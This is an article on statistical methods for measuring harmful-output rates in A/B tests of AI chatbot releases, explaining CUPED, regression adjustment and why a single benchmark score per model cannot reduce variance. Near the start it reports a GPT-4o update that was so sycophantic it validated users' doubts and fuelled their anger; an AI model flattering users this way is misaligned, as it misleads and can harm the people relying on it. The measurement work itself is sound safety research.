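# Using pre-deployment benchmark scores as control variates in A/B tests of harmful-output rates

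## What is being estimated, and what the two kinds of data are

In an A/B test of an AI model, a developer randomly assigns users to an old model (arm A) or a new model (arm B) over the same period. Chatbot developers run these tests on a small share of their traffic before a full release. They can measure common outcomes, such as thumbs-up clicks or messages sent, quite precisely. Harmful outputs appear in perhaps a few dozen of every 100,000 replies, so the comparison between arms is noisy and can miss a real increase in their rate.

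Control variates are a standard way to reduce noise in experiments. A control variate is a second quantity that varies with the estimate and whose true average is known, so the experimenter can measure its error and use it to correct part of the estimate's unknown error. The best-known version in online experiments is CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data), which uses data on each user's behaviour before the test. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) reports that CUPED cut variance by about half at the search engine Bing. AI developers have a different kind of pre-experiment data, because they score every model before release on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. The question is whether those scores can also serve as control variates.

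### The release test and its target

OpenAI described its release process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff run offline evaluations (tests on stored prompts, with no live users), experts try the model by hand, a safety team checks it, and then OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI published this description after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked good offline and in the A/B test, but turned out to be so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The A/B test had tracked clicks, preferences and usage, but nobody was grading the live replies for sycophancy.

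OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This report concerns tests of that kind. The data consist of turns, each made up of one user message and the model's reply. A grader, far more often another AI model than a person, labels each sampled turn harmful or harmless. The harmful-output rate is the share of turns labeled harmful, usually given per 100,000 turns, and the test estimates the rate in arm B minus the rate in arm A.

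The estimate is a guess at something nobody can observe directly. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, define the target of a randomised experiment through potential outcomes: each unit has one outcome that would occur under the new treatment and another that would occur under the old, and the experimenter sees only one of the two. The same idea carries over to a model release. For user *i*, let *H* be the number of harmful turns and *T* the number of all turns that the user would have during the test with a given model. The target is then

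$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i H_i(B)}{\sum_i T_i(B)} - \frac{\sum_i H_i(A)}{\sum_i T_i(A)}$$

where both sums run over all users in the test. In words, it is the harmful-output rate if everyone had the new model, minus the rate if everyone had the old one.

Under this definition, if the new model keeps distressed users talking for longer or draws them towards riskier requests, the extra harmful turns count as part of its effect. Replay, in which a candidate model answers prompts from recent live conversations, leaves out most of this change in user behaviour because the earlier conversation stays as it was.

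To complete the definition, the developer also has to choose in advance the category of harm, the grader, which users are eligible, and where in the system outputs are graded. The grading point is easy to overlook, but it can change the estimated rate. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated harm rates for the model alone and expected lower rates in production, where separate safeguards also act on what users see.

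Suppose the old model's true rate is 20 harmful turns per 100,000 and the new model's is 40, so the increase to be estimated is 20 per 100,000. For a service with a billion turns a day, that would mean 200,000 more harmful replies daily. These invented rates are close to measured ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the live rate of hateful content was 17.8 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4.

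Those two real figures come from successive releases, so comparing them mixes the effect of the model with everything else that changed between releases. Williams and colleagues found that harm rates often varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. An A/B test avoids the problem because it runs both arms over the same weeks and assigns users to them at random.

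### Bias, variance, standard error and correlation

If the developer repeated the test a thousand times, each time with a fresh random split of the users, the estimates would differ. Bias is the gap between their average and the target. Variance is their mean squared distance from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the estimate, here harmful turns per 100,000.

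Random assignment removes nearly all bias from the estimated difference in harmful-output rates. A slight bias remains because each rate is a ratio, but it shrinks as the number of users grows. Random assignment does not reduce the random variation in the estimate. With 10,000 graded turns in each arm, the example above gives an average of 2 harmful turns in arm A and 4 in arm B. If the turns are independent, arm B will have as many harmful turns as arm A, or fewer, in about 27% of repetitions, even though the new model produces them at twice the rate.

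Explaining how to reduce that scatter requires two more terms. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. At 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at 1 a plot of one against the other is a rising straight line. A covariate is a quantity recorded for each unit that the choice of arm cannot have affected, such as the number of messages a user sent in the month before the test. If users who sent more messages that month also tend to have more harmful turns during the test, the two quantities are correlated, and an analyst can correct the comparison after noticing that chance put too many heavy users into arm B.

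### Why live safety samples are small

Even a company with enormous traffic can need such corrections, because several things shrink the usable sample. First, the company deliberately gives the new model to few users at this stage, partly to limit the damage if the model is bad.

Privacy rules and technical limits exclude more of the data. Williams and colleagues could use ChatGPT conversations only from users who let their data be used to improve models. They also excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from outside developers' software, and every conversation with a file attached. These filters change the population as well as the sample size, since people who opt out of data sharing or choose a temporary chat may well ask different things from other users.

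Williams and colleagues then graded the turns using GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, with a grading prompt for each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. A sample of 700,000 conversations can therefore require up to 14 million gradings. Human experts can do far fewer. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed just over 1,800 replies and agreed with one another on 71–77% of the judgements.

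Grading errors matter more when harm is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless turn in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms per 100,000 turns, compared with 20 genuine cases under the old model in the example. The false alarms cancel out of the difference between the arms only if the grader makes them equally often for both models, and a change in the new model's style could make those error rates differ. For this reason, the rates in the example, like those of Williams and colleagues, are rates of labels from a fixed grading procedure.

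The largest obstacle, by a clear margin, is that harmful outputs are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would therefore contain about five of the first kind and one of the second, and only some of these would draw a harmful reply. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 harmful turns per 100,000 for self-harm, 39.0 for hate and 110.2 for disallowed sexual content. Their sample for that model was about 700,000 conversations from two weeks of traffic, with one turn graded in each, which gives roughly 26 self-harm cases. An early rollout with a hundredth of that sample would probably contain none.

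### What a safety benchmark contains

Harmful outputs are rare, so the builders of safety benchmarks choose prompts that are likely to elicit them. A typical example is AILuminate, a public benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, whose prompts are designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour in twelve hazard categories (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). In the general chat version, an automated evaluator grades a single reply to each prompt. MLCommons acknowledges that this single-turn format excludes harms that develop over a long conversation. The whole AILuminate family contains 59,624 text prompts, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

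OpenAI builds its main benchmark from difficult real conversations. Recent models scored close to perfect on an older set, which made it useless for comparison, so the company built a new one around cases that its existing models still handled badly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier cards that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic, and adds that the tests run without the live product's safeguards.

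Each model gets one benchmark score per category, which here means the share of its answers that are unsafe, so lower is better. OpenAI usually reports the complement, the share that are not unsafe. GPT-5.4 scored 5.7% on the hate prompts and had a live rate of 0.039%, nearly 150 times lower. This difference in scale is not a problem in itself, because a control variate has to be correlated with the estimate but doesn't have to be close to it in size.

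More worryingly, a score can change for reasons unrelated to live harm. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on the hate prompts, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies permit. Changing the evaluator's instructions or the judge model can also shift reported results substantially, a problem that *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reviews. Few benchmark builders report the uncertainty in their results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling (using whatever test items were at hand).

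### One score per model, or one prediction per live prompt

A developer can also prepare much finer-grained offline information by making a per-prompt prediction, which estimates how likely a given model is to answer each live prompt harmfully. The prediction might come from a classifier that reads the prompt, or from running the model on the same prompt many times offline. It has to be a probability because a model can answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found prompts for which a harmful output appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

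The table shows six invented turns from the example. The harm is hateful content, and the benchmark scores are 2% for the old model and 6% for the new one.

| User's request | Arm | Benchmark score of the arm's model | Predicted chance of harm, old model | Predicted chance of harm, new model | Grader's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a recipe to metric units | A | 2% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | harmless |
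| Write a joke about an ethnic group | A | 2% | 1.5% | 3% | harmless |
| Summarise an article on immigration | A | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | harmless |
| Fix a spreadsheet formula | B | 6% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | harmless |
| Continue a story told by a bigot | B | 6% | 2% | 5% | harmful |
| Plan a week of school lunches | B | 6% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | harmless |

The benchmark column has the same value in every row of an arm, so it adds no information once the arm is known. The joke about an ethnic group and the recipe both get 2%. The predictions differ from row to row, and each turn has one for each model, regardless of which model answered. Both columns could be called "pre-release safety scores", which causes a good deal of confusion.

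Scores from before the release may reduce the standard error of the estimated difference between the arms without adding bias, depending on how the developer uses them. The developer could enter each model's single benchmark score into the analysis of the A/B test, which is the most literal reading of the idea. It could attach a per-prompt prediction to every live turn and adjust for that. It could use such predictions earlier, to choose which live outputs the graders read, since checking spreadsheet questions for hate speech is mostly wasted effort. Or it could treat the benchmark as evidence about live harm in its own right, either as a prior (a starting belief, updated with live data) or as a substitute for live data.

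The two kinds of data gave conflicting results for OpenAI in March 2026. On the self-harm prompts, the share of unsafe replies rose from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 10.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant, but a review of the online experiment found no increase in undesirable replies. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) says OpenAI will investigate the difference. It gives neither the number of live turns graded nor a standard error, so a reader cannot tell whether there was no increase online or the sample was too small to detect one.

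## Theory: how CUPED reduces noise, and why one benchmark score per model cannot

A less noisy live estimate would have helped OpenAI resolve the conflict between GPT-5.3 Instant's two self-harm results. CUPED produces one from the same users, because data from before the test measure part of the chance difference between the people in the two arms. A model's benchmark score contains no information about which people ended up in which arm, so adding it to the analysis leaves the estimate unchanged, makes it noisier, or biases it.

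The idea behind CUPED is much older than online experiments. *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data* (Lin, 2013) retells a 1937 example in which a researcher wanted to estimate the average surface area of a plant's leaves. Weighing a leaf was much quicker than measuring its area, so the researcher weighed every leaf but measured the area of only a few. If the measured leaves were lighter than the plant's average leaf, their average area was probably too small as well, and the researcher could correct it upwards. Each arm of an A/B test resembles the measured leaves because it is a random sample of all the users in the test, and the developer knows something about every user, including those in the other arm.

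### The adjusted estimate

To keep the algebra short, suppose each user has one graded turn. Let *Y* be 1 if that turn is harmful and 0 if it is not, so that the harmful-output rate is a plain average of *Y*. Let *X* be a covariate, such as the number of messages the user sent in the previous month. The ordinary estimate is the mean of *Y* in arm B minus the mean of *Y* in arm A. CUPED subtracts a multiple, θ, of the same difference in *X*:

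$$\hat\Delta_\theta = (\bar Y_B - \bar Y_A) - \theta\,(\bar X_B - \bar X_A)$$

Suppose arm B's rate was 26 per 100,000 higher than arm A's, and its users had averaged 104 messages in the previous month, compared with 100 in arm A. If each extra message is associated with 0.5 more harmful turns per 100,000, then θ is 0.5 and the adjustment is 0.5 × 4 = 2. CUPED subtracts this 2 from the 26 to account for arm B's heavier users, giving an adjusted difference of 24 per 100,000.

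The new model cannot have changed *X*, because the developer recorded it before assigning anyone to an arm. If the developer split the users at random again and again, arm B would sometimes get the heavier users and sometimes the lighter ones, and the difference in *X* would average zero. This zero is the "known average" that every control variate needs. For any θ chosen in advance,

$$E[\hat\Delta_\theta] = E[\bar Y_B - \bar Y_A] - \theta \cdot 0 = \Delta$$

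so the adjusted estimate has the same target as the unadjusted one. Its variance is different. Writing *D* for a difference between arm means,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_\theta) = \operatorname{Var}(D_Y) + \theta^2 \operatorname{Var}(D_X) - 2\theta \operatorname{Cov}(D_Y, D_X)$$

This is a parabola in θ, and its lowest point is at Cov(*D_Y*, *D_X*)/Var(*D_X*). If *X* and *Y* are related in the same way in both arms, the numbers of users cancel from the top and bottom of that fraction, which leaves

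$$\theta^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\theta^*}) = (1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(D_Y)$$

where ρ is the correlation between *X* and *Y* among users in the same arm. The best θ is simply the slope of a straight line fitted to *Y* against *X*.

A correlation of 0.7 leaves 51% of the variance, and so 71% of the standard error. Without the adjustment, the developer would need almost twice as many users to get the same precision. Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* calls this ratio the "effective traffic multiplier". It equals one divided by the remaining share of variance, and Microsoft's platform shows it to experimenters for each adjusted metric. Weak covariates help very little because the formula squares the correlation, so a correlation of 0.1 removes only 1% of the variance.

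θ doesn't have to be exact, because any value between zero and twice the optimal one reduces the variance. With ρ = 0.7, a θ 1.5 times the optimal value leaves 63% of the original variance, but a θ three times the optimal value increases the variance to 247% of the original.

CUPED does not require the simplification to one turn per user. *From Augmentation to Decomposition* (Deng, Hagar and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a method for any estimate, including a percentile or a ratio such as harmful turns divided by all turns. The method adds a term whose average is zero and scales it to cancel as much noise as possible. The variance formula above still applies, but ρ is now the correlation between the original estimate and the added term across repeated random splits. This more general definition of ρ matters for benchmark scores.

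### A poor predictor does no damage

The adjusted estimate is unbiased even if *X* predicts harm poorly. For example, if *X* is a risk rating from a badly trained classifier that mistakes recipes for bomb-making instructions, random assignment still gives the two arms the same average rating over repeated splits, so the adjusted estimate stays centred on the true difference. It is only less precise than it would be with a better classifier. If the classifier rates dangerous users as safer than harmless ones, the best θ is negative, and the adjustment works as well as it would with a positive correlation of the same size, since ρ² is the same for −0.7 as for 0.7. Deng and colleagues stress in their 2023 paper that CUPED assumes no particular relationship between covariate and outcome.

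The random split therefore makes the estimate unbiased. CUPED looks very attractive for safety data because a developer could use a crude, miscalibrated or outdated safety score without first showing that it is accurate.

The covariate must be something the arm cannot affect, however well it predicts the outcome. Complaints that users file during the test, for example, would probably track harmful turns closely, but if the new model causes more complaints, the difference in *X* between arms no longer averages zero. Subtracting it then removes some of the harm from the estimate along with the noise.

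Deng and colleagues allow a controlled exception to this rule. In 25 early tests of search ranking at Airbnb, they split bookings into a part that the old and new rankings would have produced about equally and a part that depended on the ranking. The first part had about five times the noise variance of the second, and its true effects varied less than a seventh as much from test to test. Removing most of the first part from the estimate therefore removed a lot of noise and added little bias. This method requires a term that is mostly noise and hardly affected by the treatment, and past experiments that show it is.

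### Freedman's criticism and Lin's reply

In practice nobody knows the best θ, so analysts usually estimate it from the test itself. Miller (2022), in *You Can't Spell CUPED Without Frisch-Waugh-Lovell*, points out that in large samples this gives the same result as an ordinary regression of the outcome on the covariate and an indicator for the arm. The equivalence rests on a theorem that Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh published in 1933. The long argument among statisticians about whether to use regression at all in analysing randomised experiments therefore applies to CUPED too.

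The statistician David Freedman made the sharpest criticism of regression adjustment in *On Regression Adjustments in Experiments with Several Treatments* (2008). He worked with potential outcomes and treated random assignment as the only source of chance. Regression makes further assumptions, including that a treatment has the same effect on everyone, and randomisation does not make them true. Freedman showed that, as a result, adjustment can bias the estimate or make it less precise, and the usual formula can give the wrong standard error.

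One of his examples is a trial with six subjects and three treatments. Treatment B raises every subject's outcome by exactly 1 compared with treatment A. The regression estimate of that effect, averaged over the possible assignments, is −1.39, which has the wrong sign.

Lin accepted the mathematics but argued that the problems are small or easy to fix in large enough samples. To avoid losing precision, he gives each arm its own slope. The analyst regresses *Y* on *X* separately in each arm, uses each line to predict the average outcome for everyone in the test, and subtracts one prediction from the other. A single regression gives the same answer if it also includes the treatment-by-covariate interaction, which is the product of the arm indicator and the centred covariate. Lin proved that adjustment with these interactions cannot reduce precision in large samples, even if the true relationship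 is far from linear.

This matters in tests such as early model releases, where the old model usually has far more users. In an example from Lin, the large arm has nine times as many people as the small one, and the slope is 10 in the large arm and 2 in the small one. If the large arm's average *X* is 1 below the average for the whole test, the small arm's must be 9 above it. The right corrections are 10 for the large arm and 18 for the small one, in opposite directions, so the difference between the arms should move by 28. A single shared slope is about 9.2, because most of the data come from the large arm, and it moves the difference by about 92.

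Lin also simulated an experiment with 1,000 subjects under conditions he chose to be unfavourable to adjustment, and repeated the random assignment 40,000 times. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate in thousandths of the outcome's unit.

| Method | 75% of subjects in arm A | 50% in arm A | 25% in arm A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 93 | 53 | 142 |
| Regression with one shared slope | 171 | 47 | 180 |
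| Regression with interactions | 81 | 47 | 99 |

When the arms are the same size, a regression with one shared slope does as well as one with a separate slope for each arm, because the shared slope's errors in the two arms cancel. A developer limited mainly by the cost of grading can get close to this case by grading equal numbers of turns from the old and new models.

Lin recommended calculating the standard errors with the Huber–White, or "sandwich", formula, which does not assume that outcomes vary equally for everyone. He proved that in large samples these standard errors are either correct or too large, so the confidence intervals are not too narrow.

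The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*. With a hundred times as many people, the bias falls to a hundredth of its size and the standard error to a tenth. The bias can be negligible even in a small experiment. Using data on 157 male students from a Canadian trial of financial incentives, Lin estimated the bias at 0.0002 grade points, against a standard error of 0.146.

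*Exact Bias Correction for Linear Adjustment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Chang, Middleton and Aronow, 2021) derives formulas that cancel even this bias exactly in samples of any size. In its simulations with 24 subjects, however, the corrected estimates sometimes had a larger typical error than the uncorrected ones. *Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Abadie, Ghadiri and colleagues, 2025) also removes the bias exactly, with a leave-one-out method.

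The bias arises because the estimated θ depends on the same random split as the difference in *X*. Lin mentions in passing a simpler way to avoid it, which is to fix θ beforehand, for example by estimating it from last month's traffic on the old model. The adjusted estimate is then exactly unbiased. This should suit tests of harmful outputs particularly well, because Lin's results assume that no small group of observations has much influence, and when 10,000 turns contain two harmful ones, those two almost entirely determine the fitted slope.

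Lin did agree with Freedman on one point, that an analyst who can choose among many covariates can pick the one that gives the most welcome answer. A developer about to launch a model has an obvious reason to do so. Freedman advised publishing the plain rates first and the regression afterwards, which takes no extra effort and would suit a safety report well.

This seems to settle the general dispute. Regression adjustment of an A/B test is safe with large samples, a covariate fixed in advance, interactions and robust standard errors. But this assumes that *X* is a proper covariate.

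### A benchmark score in the place of the covariate

If 2% of the old model's benchmark answers and 5% of the new model's are unsafe, every user in arm A has *X* = 2 and every user in arm B has *X* = 5. This gap is slightly smaller than the one in the earlier table, but the true effect is still 20 harmful turns per 100,000.

The result depends on how the company's software estimates θ. *Bridging Control Variates and Regression Adjustment in A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and Qin, 2025) compares the formulas that large companies use. Booking, Statsig and Walmart calculate one θ from all users, while Meta and Microsoft calculate a separate θ for each arm. With ordinary covariates and arms of equal size, the choice hardly affects the estimate.

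With a benchmark score, the pooled formula always returns an effect of exactly zero. Plotted against *X*, all the data lie on two vertical lines, one at 2 and one at 5. The best-fitting straight line goes through the mean of each arm, so its slope is the observed difference divided by 3. Multiplying that slope by the gap of 3 gives back the whole observed difference, and subtracting this leaves nothing:

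$$(\bar Y_B - \bar Y_A) - \frac{\bar Y_B - \bar Y_A}{5-2}\,(5-2) = 0$$

The result would be zero whether the new model were twice or a thousand times as harmful as the old one. The usual variance formula treats the estimated θ as a constant and measures scatter within each arm, where the score does not vary, so it would give the same standard error as the unadjusted test. A reader would see an estimate of zero with a normal confidence interval and conclude that the release was safe.

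The failure is easier to see in the formula with a separate θ for each arm. The score is constant within an arm, so its variance and its covariance with *Y* are both zero, and the slope θ is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

A regression that contains both the arm and the score does no better. Let *B* be 1 for users of the new model and 0 for users of the old one. The score is then 2 + 3*B*, and substituting this into the regression gives

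$$Y = \alpha + \tau B + \beta X + \varepsilon = (\alpha + 2\beta) + (\tau + 3\beta)\,B + \varepsilon$$

The data can determine the sum τ + 3β, which is the ordinary difference between the arms, but not τ and β separately. If that difference is 20, an effect of 20 with β = 0, an effect of 5 with β = 5, and an effect of −10 with β = 10 all fit the data equally well. Adding users does not help, because each new user has one of the same two benchmark scores.

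In a technical appendix, Freedman wrote that the regression estimate is "ill-defined" if a covariate is a linear combination of the treatment indicators. He treated this as a rare result of an unlucky assignment and suggested that the easiest course was to assume the problem away. With one benchmark score per model, the score is such a combination in every assignment.

Statistical software typically handles such a regression by dropping one of the redundant columns. If it drops the score, the analyst gets the unadjusted estimate. If it drops the arm, the entire effect of the new model appears in the coefficient on the benchmark score.

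A score can predict outcomes across the whole test and still remove no noise, as Miller shows with an invented example. The variance of the outcome is 4.0 in one arm and 4.2 in the other, but 16.5 when he combines them, because a treatment effect of about 7 separates the two groups. A variable that is constant within each arm can account for at most the extra 12.4 or so, which comes from the treatment effect itself. The uncertainty of the estimate comes from the variance within each arm, which such a variable does not reduce.

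### Choosing θ in advance gives a fixed bias

A developer might avoid estimating θ from the test and bring in a value from elsewhere. Suppose that in past releases each additional percentage point on the benchmark went with about 5 more harmful turns per 100,000. Setting θ = 5 and subtracting as CUPED does gives an average estimate of

$$E[\hat\Delta_\theta] = \Delta - \theta\,(s_B - s_A) = 20 - 5 \times (5 - 2) = 5$$

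where *s* is a model's benchmark score. The bias is −θ(*s_B* − *s_A*), here −15, so three quarters of the real increase disappears. With θ = 8 the average estimate would be −4, and the more harmful model would look like an improvement.

Subtracting the constant 15 from every possible result does not change the variance, so the adjustment adds bias without improving precision. A larger sample does not reduce this bias. It narrows the confidence interval around 5, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

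The error also runs in the wrong direction. As long as θ is positive, the adjustment lowers the estimate of live harm when the new model scores worse than the old one on the safety benchmark, and raises it when the new model scores better. If the two scores were swapped, with 5% for the old model and 2% for the new one, the same live data would give an average estimate of 35.

CUPED treats a difference in *X* between the arms as chance variation in which users were assigned to each, and corrects for it. The gap between two benchmark scores is a difference between the models, and the test is meant to measure the effects of that difference. Correcting for the gap would be like comparing two fertilisers and then subtracting the extra yield that nitrogen content predicts. The word "pre-experiment" in CUPED's name can mislead here, because the developer did measure both scores before the test.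 But the score assigned to each user depends entirely on the user's arm, so it is not a covariate.

Airbnb's approximate version of the method does not solve this problem, because it relies on a term with a lot of noise and almost no treatment effect. The gap between the two models' benchmark scores is a treatment difference, and it has no noise when both scores are already recorded.

### Correlation across models is a different quantity

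A correlation between benchmark scores and live harm rates across models does not show that the score can reduce variance in an A/B test. Suppose a developer has released 15 models and finds that this correlation is 0.7. Putting 0.7 into the formula 1 − ρ² gives 0.51, which could be misread as a 49% reduction in variance.

But the ρ in the formula is the correlation across repetitions of the same test, with the same two models and a new random split of users each time. In some repetitions, arm B would get more than its share of people who ask for racist jokes, and the estimate would come out too high. A useful control variate has to come out high in those same repetitions. The benchmark scores are 2% and 5% in every repetition, so they cannot correlate with the error. This would be true even if benchmark scores predicted live rates perfectly across all models.

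The correlation across models is still useful as evidence about the likely size of the effect. An analyst can express that evidence as a prior and combine it with live data. This pulls the estimate towards the benchmark's prediction, whereas CUPED subtracts the prediction.

### Known scores and noisy benchmarks

By definition, a control variate adjustment subtracts from each score its own known average. If the scores are the numbers on file, their averages are 5 and 2, and the adjustment becomes θ × [(5 − 5) − (2 − 2)], which is zero for every θ. This removes the bias, but the result is the unadjusted estimate, with no contribution from the scores.

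Benchmark scores are themselves noisy. A model might give unsafe answers to 2% of one set of 1,000 prompts and 2.5% of another. Suppose the developer drew the prompts at random from a much larger pool and knew each model's score on the entire pool. If *Z* is the measured gap between the models' scores minus the true gap, it would vary from one set of prompts to another. Because *Z* would average zero, it would meet the requirement for unbiasedness.

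It still cannot reduce the noise in the live estimate. Deng and colleagues remark that almost any term with an average of zero will reduce the variance, because the analyst can choose its sign and size. The exception is a term that is uncorrelated with the estimate. The developer drew the benchmark prompts separately from the users, and an unlucky set of prompts gives no clue to which users chance later put into arm B. The covariance is therefore zero, and

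$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta_\theta) = \operatorname{Var}(D_Y) + \theta^2 \operatorname{Var}(Z)$$

which is smallest at θ = 0. Any other value adds noise. With 100,000 graded turns in each arm and true rates of 20 and 40 per 100,000, the standard error of the live difference is about 7.7 per 100,000. If each model answers its own random set of 1,000 benchmark prompts, the gap between the scores has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. At θ = 5 this adds 28% to the variance and raises the standard error to about 8.8.

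The same automated grader may label both the benchmark answers and the live replies. If it wrongly marks the new model's style as harmful, both the benchmark gap and the live difference come out too large. This error recurs in every repetition of the test, however users are assigned to the arms, so it is a bias in the labels and does not link the two sources of noise. A control variate cannot remove that bias. Correcting it would take better labels for at least some of the outputs.

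Some people whose real conversations went into OpenAI's benchmark could also end up in the A/B test, which would link the two. Their earlier conversations may well help predict their harmful turns, but the benchmark loses this information when it averages thousands of conversations into one number per model.

### Variation within an arm

An offline score can therefore reduce variance only if it differs between live users or turns in the same arm and correlates with harm. *HERO* (2026), a method for evaluating successive versions of a generative model, builds its control variates from features of individual prompts. It reduces variance if those features correlate with each prompt's contribution to the estimate, and has essentially no effect otherwise.

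Per-prompt predictions can meet this condition. In the earlier table of six invented turns, the predictions differ between the joke about an ethnic group and the recipe, although both turns are in arm A. If arm B happens to get more requests for such jokes, its average prediction rises, and an analyst can correct for the imbalance.

The analyst must use the same rule to compute the covariate for every turn, whichever model answered it. Either the old model's or the new model's predictions would work if used for all six turns. If the analyst instead used each arm's own model, the covariate would differ between arms even if both received identical prompts. Over the six prompts in the table, the average prediction is 0.59% for the old model and 1.34% for the new one, a gap of 0.75 percentage points. Subtracting a multiple of that gap would bring back the bias of the benchmark score.

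## Theory: offline predictions made for each live prompt

An analyst can use each model's own predictions and still avoid that bias. The gap between the two arms' average predictions comes partly from the predicted effect of the new model and partly from chance differences in the prompts each arm received. With both models' predictions for every prompt in the test, the analyst can separate these parts and correct only for the chance differences.

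### Where the predictions can come from

The prediction that takes the least compute comes from a risk classifier that reads the prompt and returns a probability. Arbour and colleagues suggest getting this probability from a language model, either by reading off the probability it gives to the word "Yes" or by averaging 10 to 20 sampled answers. Both methods failed on their data from an email marketing test, where the model gave nearly every customer a probability close to zero. Asking it for a number from 0 to 100 worked better. A developer would have to check on past traffic which version correlates with harm.

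A developer can also use benchmark scores as predictions by splitting them by topic and giving each live prompt the score for its topic. A request for a joke about an ethnic group gets the model's score on hate prompts, and a request for a recipe gets zero. These scores vary within an arm, so they can reduce noise, but they are crude. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues list a benchmark score of 0.0% for non-violent wrongdoing but a live rate of 11.4 per 100,000 turns. Topic matching would therefore give a request for help with fraud the same score as a request for a recipe.

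Replay is the most direct source of predictions and the most expensive. Williams and colleagues take a stored conversation up to one user message, delete everything after it, have the candidate model write the next reply, and grade only that reply. They replayed the previous model's traffic to forecast the candidate's behavior after release. For a covariate, the developer would instead replay the A/B test's own prompts on both models several times and use the share of harmful replies to each prompt as the prediction. Replaying 100,000 prompts twenty times on each model means generating and grading 4 million replies. Even then, if a model answers a given prompt harmfully once in 200 attempts, about 90% of sets of twenty replays would contain no harmful reply. Training a classifier on the replay results would smooth out some of this noise.

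The prompts are live, so the developer has to compute these predictions during or after the test. They are still offline predictions because they don't use the live reply, and the models, classifier and benchmark all exist before release.

### Correcting each arm against all the prompts

Let *q*(A) be the predicted chance that the old model answers a given prompt harmfully, and *q*(B) the same for the new model. For now, treat each prompt as a separate unit that the arm cannot have affected. The adjusted estimate is

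$$\hat\Delta = (\bar Y_B - \bar Y_A) + \beta_B\,[\bar q_{\text{all}}(B) - \bar q_{\text{arm B}}(B)] - \beta_A\,[\bar q_{\text{all}}(A) - \bar q_{\text{arm A}}(A)]$$

where "all" means an average over every unit in both arms, and the slopes β set how much of the correction to apply. Here is an invented example, with all figures per 100,000.

| | Old model, arm A | New model, arm B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
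| Observed harmful-output rate | 25 | 37 | 12 |
| Average prediction, all units | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Average prediction, units that received this model | 33 | 48 | 15 |
| Rate after full correction (slope 1) | 22 | 39 | 17 |
| Rate after correction with slope 0.1 | 24.7 | 37.2 | 12.5 |

Arm A happened to receive prompts that were riskier than the test average by 3 per 100,000, so the correction lowers its rate. Arm B's prompts were safer than average by 2 per 100,000, so the correction raises its rate. With the full correction, the estimated effect rises from 12 to 17 per 100,000.

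The raw gap between the arms' predictions, 48 − 33 = 15, combines a predicted effect of 20 with a chance imbalance of −5. Subtracting the whole gap would also remove the predicted effect, giving 12 − 15 = −3, and the new model would look safer than the old one. Subtracting only the imbalance gives 12 − (−5) = 17.

Arbour and colleagues call the fully corrected version the model-assisted estimate, and machine-learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference. Like CUPED, it is unbiased however poor the predictions are, because each bracketed term averages to zero over repeated random splits. In the example, both models' predictions are higher than the observed rates. This does no harm, because any constant error appears in both averages inside a bracket and cancels.

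### How much of the correction to apply

Poor predictions can still add noise. If ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes within an arm, and κ is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the outcomes, the design effect of the full correction is

$$1 + \kappa - 2\rho\sqrt{\kappa}$$

Arbour and colleagues simplify this by rescaling the predictions to have the same variance as the outcomes, so κ = 1 and the design effect is 2(1 − ρ). Full correction then helps only if ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.3 it raises the variance by 40%.

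This threshold is easy to misread when harm is rare. In general, full correction reduces variance when the slope of outcomes on predictions exceeds one half, and the threshold is equivalent to this condition only after rescaling. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated, so that about 2% of the prompts it rates at 2% lead to harmful replies. The slope is then 1, and full correction is best even if ρ is only 0.1, although it removes just 1% of the variance. If the same classifier's scores were all ten times too high, the correlation would still be 0.1, but the best slope would be 0.1 and full correction would raise the variance by 80%.

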